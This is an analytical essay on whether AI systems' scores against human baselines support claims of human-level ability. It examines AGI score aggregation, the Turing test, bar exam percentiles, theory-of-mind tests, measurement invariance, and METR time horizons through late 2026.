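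A round number such as 80% can be a good criterion-referenced threshold if competent chart-reading requires that score. But meeting it can't show that a system matches a well-educated adult unless someone has measured how such adults perform. The total of 57% therefore combines measured human averages, percentiles and the authors' judgements of proficiency.

A typical educated adult would score below 100%, so it would also be a mistake to read GPT-5's 57% as a little over halfway to that adult's level. About half of such adults are slower than average on any given task, so as a group they would earn about five of the ten points for speed. On Raven's matrices, a person at the median earns half the available points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested abilities. They don't report what ordinary educated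 adults would score, so it is hard to say how far GPT-5 was from them.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from 2025, not current AI.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and nothing for long-term memory storage, and in a simple total the high score offsets the zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

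Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total instead. In his view, general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a severe weakness in one can limit what a system does with the others. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in each domain, and $p$ controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the ordinary average at $p = 1$, and low scores count for more as $p$ falls. At $p = 0$ it gives the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

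GPT-5's result falls from 58% at $p = 1$ to 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$ and about zero at $p = -1$. Fourati's 58% total is one point higher than the published figure. The final score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati is right that the ordinary average hides gaps, but the figure of 24% is less meaningful than it looks because it depends heavily on how he treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. If GPT-5 scored 1% instead of zero for memory storage, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice, its final score would rise to about 36%.

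Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where the Pro version scored about 18% and the High version about 10%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved depends on how hard the designers made them. The human level on this scale is also unclear. The official leaderboard lists people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark's technical paper implies about 53%.

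The agreement may not have lasted either. GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the puzzles by April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Under Fourati's formula, a system with no long-term memory storage can't score above about 38%, even if it is perfect at everything else. If GPT-5.5 still lacked that ability, its scores on the two measures would be far apart.

Reynolds (2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*) objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so the two weaknesses shouldn't lower the score equally. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and gives an illustrative set with 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

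However, applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. A system with no memory storage loses seven points instead of ten, and knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, where GPT-5 did well, count for more. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional, but they show how hard it is to fix the problem by reweighting, because a missing ability can't lower a weighted sum by more than its weight. If memory is essential, the simplest solution is to give it a separate floor that a system has to pass whatever its total.

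Reynolds also objects that the scores come from a single test. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and 30% on similar problems a day later, and asks which score should count. A model with fixed weights doesn't lose skill overnight, so the drop would have to come from differences in the problems or from context the model no longer had. Either would be worth knowing about, and checking for such a drop by retesting with new questions takes little effort.

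These disputes matter because the same results can support opposite conclusions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds under definitions based on task performance but fails under definitions based on human test batteries like Hendrycks and colleagues', or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be decided without evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so the classification is tentative. He adds that a company's financial interest in a particular verdict doesn't necessarily make its definition wrong, but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

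### Percentiles of a representative sample

The framework from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoids most of the arbitrary cut-offs. Evaluators report the percentage of a representative sample of adults that a system outperforms on each of ten faculties. Eight are basic, including attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed isn't among the ten, and the framework has no total in which a strength could offset a weakness.

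According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

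They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If scores follow a normal distribution and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people are at or below the median on all ten, so a system exactly at the median on every faculty would be worse than the other 91% on at least one. The problem is much smaller for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would match at least 90% of people on all ten, whatever the correlations.

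Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences on easy tasks. If nearly all adults get 19 or 20 out of 20 questions right, a system that gets 18 right will be near the bottom of the distribution despite being correct 90% of the time. For a job where 90% is enough, the percentile would be misleading, so an evaluator should publish the raw scores too.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with three hypothetical systems and don't score any real ones. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and models may have seen the answers, and they identify large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, it also launched a contest for outside researchers to design tests for five abilities. Evaluators need such tests, and human results on them, before they can use the framework to measure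 AI systems.

### The Turing test as a target

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can lose by being too good. In one of Turing's examples, the machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing explained that the machine would make deliberate mistakes because an interrogator could easily identify it by its perfect arithmetic. The game therefore sets a target for each answer, though a calculator that behaved this way would be useless.

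In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) tested several models. Each interrogator spent five minutes in simultaneous text conversations with a person and a model, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person familiar with internet slang.

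GPT-4.5 passed if a pass only requires that interrogators can't reliably identify the machine, which makes 50% a floor. But it missed the 50% target that applies if the machine must be indistinguishable from a person, because interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time. They were picking up on a real difference between the model and the people, but misinterpreting it. Someone who knew about this pattern could have reversed every verdict and been right 73% of the time.

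Meta's Llama 3.1 came closer to the target. Interrogators chose it 56% of the time when it used the same persona, which was not significantly different from chance. But this doesn't establish that it was indistinguishable from people. Even with 200 games, a 95% interval around 56% would run from about 49% to 63%, so an equivalence test with a margin of five points would fail.

The instructions also had a large effect. Without the persona, interrogators chose the same model, GPT-4.5, as the human only 36% of the time. The test seems to measure how well a model and its instructions together fit people's expectations of a stranger in a short chat. This is useful to anyone worried about impersonation online, but it provides little evidence of how the model produces its replies.

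### A careful driver's reaction time

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. It requires these cars to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The regulation's guidance includes a simple model of such a driver for deciding which collisions those are.

When another car cuts in, the model driver notices once that car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking force 0.6 seconds later. At 60 kilometres per hour, the model driver's car travels about 19 metres before the brakes begin to work. Engineers can use these numbers to simulate thousands of situations with different speeds and distances. If the model driver would have stopped in time, the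 collision counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid it. The regulation doesn't set the same requirement for situations in which the model driver would also have crashed.

The automated car doesn't have to match the human reaction time. The regulation uses that time only to calculate which collisions the car must avoid, so the threshold is a floor on results. A car that detects the danger by radar and brakes within a tenth of a second complies, and it would gain nothing by waiting 0.75 seconds to imitate a person. The regulation needs no claim about mechanism because its purpose is to protect other road users, who are equally safe whether or not the car avoids them by a process like human perception. A psychologist who wanted to use the car's software as a theory of human driving would instead need the reaction time as a target, and would count the faster reaction as a failure.

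The model driver is set by policy rather than by measuring average drivers. Real drivers get tired and look at their phones, whereas the model driver always reacts in the same time, so in this respect the standard is higher than typical human performance. It is lower in another respect, because the model driver reacts only after another vehicle has begun to drift. An experienced driver who sees a van rapidly approaching a slow lorry in the next lane may slow down before the van moves, expecting it to pull out. An automated car could therefore meet the standard and still hit a van that a careful person would have avoided. Regulators could correct this by making the model driver react earlier in such situations, and the manufacturer could meet the stricter floor by any method that worked.

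## From a matching score to the ability the test measures in people

Regulators can settle for a car that avoids collisions, but claims about language models often go further. When a model matches people on a test of reasoning, evaluators may conclude that it can reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The test measures a certain ability in people.
2. The system scores as well as people do.
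3. So the system has that ability.

The conclusion follows from these two premises only if the test measures the same thing in the system as in people, a condition called measurement invariance.

### Construct validity and measurement invariance

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists can't observe an ability directly, so they check whether scores behave as their theory predicts. For example, scores on a reasoning test should rise with scores on other reasoning tests and should predict how well people solve problems elsewhere. These checks can take decades. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which lets people manipulate information as well as store it. Psychologists proposed it in 1974, and in the 1990s they were still gathering evidence, all of it from people, that it is distinct from short-term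 memory.

*Measurement invariance* has a standard formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues use:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the test result, $\xi$ is the underlying ability, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution of results. The equation requires that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic question about cricket scores could violate this condition, because American pupils might get it wrong more often than equally numerate English pupils who know more about cricket. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the definition assumes both groups have the trait being measured, which is often disputed for machines.

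Researchers can test for invariance by estimating how strongly each answer depends on the trait:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that dependence for question $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Sühr and colleagues apply this to a personality questionnaire with the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers ($0.60^2$). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

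This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the runs of GPT-4 differed only through partly random word choice. They resemble one person answering 100 times more than 100 different people. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models that took this questionnaire tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people. Their answers could still look consistent on a common reliability check, so an evaluator who ran only that check could have missed the problem.

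A system can also easily match a human average on the questionnaire without having the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. Designers reverse the scoring of some statements, so that agreeing with "is outgoing" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "tends to be quiet" lowers it. A program that answers 4 to every statement without reading it gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second. Its average is 3, which is within the human range.

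Ability tests have a related weakness, because they rely on correlations found among people. Memory span predicts people's reasoning scores. If the correlation were 0.5, people one standard deviation above the mean on span would average half a standard deviation above the mean on reasoning. A span test that takes a few minutes can therefore serve as a proxy for many other abilities. But the correlation need not hold across AI systems, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede for reasoning tests. For example, a program that only copies text has a perfect span but cannot reason.

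Scores on different tests often rise together across AI systems. Sühr and colleagues suggest that this may largely reflect model size and the amount of training data. A short test could still be a useful stand-in, but evaluators would need to estimate the correlation from AI systems, and it could disappear as soon as a developer trained a model for that test.

### How benchmark designers support their claims

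The review by Bean and colleagues, which found that about a third of benchmarks have a human baseline, was mainly about construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each one's intended measurement, tasks, scoring and conclusions. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

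About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, separate it from other demands such as the answer format, choose representative questions, and acknowledge the limits of reused material. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare scores, analyse errors, and explain why the test is valid. The advice on reused material matters most for human thresholds, because exam writers make choices that suit people. In a mathematics competition without calculators,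 for instance, they pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers, although a student with the same score could use a calculator for them.

### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates generally have to pass before they can practise. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an announcement from Illinois Institute of Technology, the university of one of the researchers who tested the model, gives GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half as 75%, against a human average of 68%. The other half consists of essays and other written tasks.

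Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later recalculated the percentile. The published figure is close to GPT-4's percentile among people who took the Illinois exam in February, but most February candidates have already failed the July exam. The table gives his estimates for several groups, the last two of which assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

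| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written half |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score almost exactly, but he doubted the essay scores because the graders had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners. He also found that better instructions, with worked examples, raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score from 71% to 80%. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

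This dispute is about which people to compare GPT-4 with. Even if everyone agreed that it scored in the 90th percentile, we still wouldn't know whether the exam measures legal ability in a language model. Some critics doubt that it measures legal ability well enough even in people. *Practice-Ready Licensing*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, argues that US bar exams fall short of their purpose of protecting the public from incompetent lawyers.

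The exam has another weakness when the candidate is a language model. Its designers had little reason to test whether candidates invent court cases, because law graduates very rarely do. Models have done so often enough that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in 2025 for citing fake cases generated by an AI system, as Sühr and colleagues recount. An exam that doesn't test for this can still be reasonable for people, but it misses one of the most important facts about a model.

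Developers can also train a model for the exam itself. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports on models trained to answer the multiple-choice questions. These models are good only at questions in that format, and the paper warns against inferring that they could support lawyers. The exam would also overstate the ability of a person who had practised only on past exams, but that person would have been through law school.

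Later exam results show why a strong multiple-choice score means less for a model than for a person. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top scorers in Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 14 to 25 points on three of them. On three written papers from another exam, however, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total (about 228 on average, against 203 for the model). A person who beat the best candidates by 20 points on multiple-choice questions would probably write excellent papers too. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), which uses free-text questions from Greek bar exams, 11 of 13 models passed, but all of them did worst at citing the right articles of law.

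The evidence for legal ability has since become much stronger. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that 16 professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* adds that they flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than human ones. This is better evidence than the bar exam because experts judged full explanations, including whether they would mislead a reader. But it only supports a claim about explaining contract law, and a lawyer also has to find out what the client's problem is. The inference from GPT-4's exam score was weak in 2023, even if something close to its conclusion is true of the best models now.

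### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, a girl reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. Children pass if they say she expects chocolate. Few of them will have met the story before, so they have to separate her belief from what they know. A language model may have processed many versions of the story, along with articles explaining the answer.

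Michal Kosinski gave a series of models 40 false-belief tasks in a study first posted in 2023. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly on the false-belief story, on three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and on reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while a GPT-3 model from late 2022 solved 20%.

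Tomer Ullman responded to the early results by changing small details in the stories. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the girl would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman tried only a handful of stories on one model, so his results are weak evidence of how often models fail. But they show that this model could answer the original question without keeping track of what the girl could see. Kosinski's matched stories made it less likely that GPT-4 was doing the same, though they did not rule out other shortcuts.

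In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues used short stories to test whether models use what they infer about other people. In one story, which Hendrycks and colleagues include among their examples, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, unaware that the crisps inside are mouldy, and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o was about 96% accurate when asked whether characters like Mary knew about the problem. It was only about 50% accurate at predicting what they would do next, such as pay or report the mould, which is no better than guessing between two options. Its accuracy fell to 15% when judging whether the characters' behaviour was reasonable, and it often treated them as if they should have known what only the reader had been told.

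By 2025 the best models had passed the standard tests of theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues required a model to reach the human-level cut-offs on two benchmarks to get full marks for theory of mind. They gave GPT-5 full marks and GPT-4 none. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued the same year that such benchmarks test whether a model can predict another agent's behaviour but not whether it can adapt to it. In repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, the models they tested could often predict the moves of a partner who used a very simple strategy, but failed to choose the best reply.

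The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning, two of which test theory of mind. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. A model that gave the official answer to every question would therefore often disagree with people.

Together, these results strongly suggest that recent models do more than repeat familiar stories, and they support the claim that the models can answer questions about what people believe. They don't settle whether the models take those beliefs into account when nobody asks. Most of the failures come from older models, so evaluators would need to repeat the tests on current ones.

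### Failing the test despite having the ability

If a test isn't invariant, a low score is as hard to interpret as a high one. In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, Chaz Firestone drew on an old distinction between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what somebody does on a particular occasion. In the classic example, Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think that babies do know but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements, as Melanie Mitchell explains in her 2025 conference lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

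Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a similar problem in small language models in 2024. A model that is asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to understand the question as well as the sentence. Hu and Frank asked models this question directly, and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Several small models did well on the probability comparison and badly on the direct question. The difference between the two methods was smaller in larger models, so an evaluator who used only direct questions could mistake an improvement in following instructions for an improvement in grammar.

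People often get help with a test that models don't. Andrew Lampinen re-examined the finding that people handle deeply nested sentences better than language models. The people had received instructions and practice with feedback, and the models hadn't. When he gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it outperformed the people, so the earlier comparison had partly measured the effect of the instructions and practice.

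A test can understate one model's ability and overstate another's, and so rank them in the wrong order. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on stories about social blunders, such as a guest who insults some curtains without realising that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 scored below people because it often declined to say whether the speaker knew, on the grounds that the story didn't specify. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered almost perfectly. Llama 2 scored above people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say the speaker didn't know even when the story implied otherwise.

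Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use *anthropocentric bias* for two mistakes of this kind. An evaluator may overlook an obstacle that affects a model but not people, such as a limit on answer length that leaves no room for intermediate steps. Or an evaluator may acknowledge that a model succeeds but deny that it has the ability because its method isn't human. They are right about the second mistake if an ability is defined by what its possessor can do. A system that adds correctly for any pair of numbers can add, even if it doesn't carry digits as schoolchildren do.

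Defenders of a model could explain away every failure as a problem of performance rather than ability. They can avoid this by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it, and checking that the score rises. They must also make sure that their help doesn't do part of the task. Gu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour from about 50% to 93% by reminding it of its earlier answer about what the character knew and prompting it to think about the character's state of mind. The model could therefore make the prediction with help. But recognising that the character's knowledge matters is part of theory of mind, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o already had the whole ability.

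### Evidence that a test works the same way

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. To say that a system reasons as well as the median adult, they need evidence of something close to full measurement invariance, because the claim compares amounts of the same ability. If they claim only that the system can reason, they need to show that it would have been unlikely to reach the score without reasoning.

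Evaluators can start by checking whether the same questions are hard for people and for the system. In a 2023 paper, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule was the same, so the model's score depended heavily on something other than its ability to apply the rule. A similar order of difficulty for people and the system would be encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because questions about rare words, for instance, may be hard for each for different reasons. Checking whether they make the same errors is a more demanding test.

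Evaluators can also alter the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone with the ability. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. Without the human results, the models might have done worse only because the new puzzles were harder. Evaluators need to keep writing new variations, because developers may train later models on the published ones.

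Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples, and asked them to explain the rule as well as give the answer. When the models received the puzzles as grids of numbers and produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which people never saw. When the models received images instead, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example because they had misjudged its size. Judging the models by accuracy alone would have overestimated their grasp of the rules when they received numbers and underestimated it when they received images.

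The most useful evidence would show whether scores predict what systems do outside the test, as they do for people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked this for 17 models with human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. Ability tests may well predict behaviour better, because a model can learn to give acceptable answers about its attitudes more easily than it can fake a correct solution. To find out, researchers could test many AI systems and compare their scores with their performance on separate tasks that require the same ability. The scores would also have to predict success better than model size does, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

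## Human working time and professional work as yardsticks

The most direct way to test whether a system can do professional work is to give it tasks that resemble that work and compare its results with people's. Some evaluators use the time people need as the human yardstick, and others use the quality of the work people produce.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and named it the *time horizon*.

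METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these specialists have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task.

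METR then runs the AI system six times on each task and records which attempts succeed. Success generally becomes less likely as the human time increases, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the system succeeds on a task that takes people time $t$, and $b$ is how steeply $P$ falls each time $t$ doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

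Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours and $b$ is 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon:

$$h_{80} = 10 \times 2^{-\ln(4)/0.6} \approx 2 \text{ hours}$$

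One could therefore say this system works at the level of a ten-hour, two-hour or 20-minute task, depending on the success rate required. A programmer who can quickly tell whether the code works might be happy with 50%, but someone who can't check the result needs a much higher rate.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A 99% horizon would also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. For a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while the logistic curve above gives three minutes.

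A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes of human working time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

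### What the human hours measure

The human time represents the difficulty of the task. The calculation leaves out the system's running time, and METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a system can work alone for ten hours. An evaluator also can't create a 1,000-hour task by combining 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, because METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces.

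Human time is a reasonable measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems, but difficulty does not rise evenly with it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

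A ten-hour horizon also doesn't imply parity with people on ten-hour tasks, because people fail too, and METR's human times come from the attempts that succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task length at which the model succeeds more often than people do. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is closer to what "human-level" usually means, but METR gives the human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and some may have given up on work they could have done.

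Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who failed would presumably have needed more time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The participants' lack of context has the opposite effect. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who have to learn things that an established employee already knows. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. So if a system can do a task that takes a newcomer eight hours, an established employee might finish the same task in one or two. The newcomer's time is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but it makes the system look too capable to one considering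 whether to replace an established employee.

Longer tasks tend to differ from short ones in more than length. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the shortest tasks in METR's tests include simple questions about programming language syntax, while one eight-hour task requires custom code for graphics processors. A model could fail the eight-hour task because it doesn't know enough about graphics processors, even if it can stay on course through a long project. The time horizon combines these abilities, so it is impossible to tell from a longer horizon alone which of them has improved.

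Measurements of long tasks are also less precise. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has fewer long tasks and more often has to estimate how long they take humans instead of measuring it. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Better measurements are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can spare a month.

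The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest participants, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this.

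### The time horizon in November 2026

Kwa and colleagues originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them. This direct comparison is better evidence than the time horizon that the models can do such work.

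Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that require judgement too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

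Horizons also seem to be much shorter on the work people actually give to AI systems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI's own report also found, as Newsroom America notes, that its models did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic way to check the answer. An employee's request often has neither, and working out what the client or manager wants can be a large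 part of the job.

### Comparing finished work

Evaluators can avoid converting difficulty into hours by giving a system the same work a professional has done and having people compare the results. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the system's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

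In October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These results allow a rough check of whether time horizons carry over to other work. With a slope of 0.6, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would predict a success rate of about 20% on a project of the median length, and a horizon of 27 hours would predict about 68%. The best scores at the two dates were 2.5% and 41.3%. Exact agreement is unlikely because the projects vary in length and many are visual, but the software horizon clearly overstated what systems could do for these clients, although it correctly suggested rapid progress.

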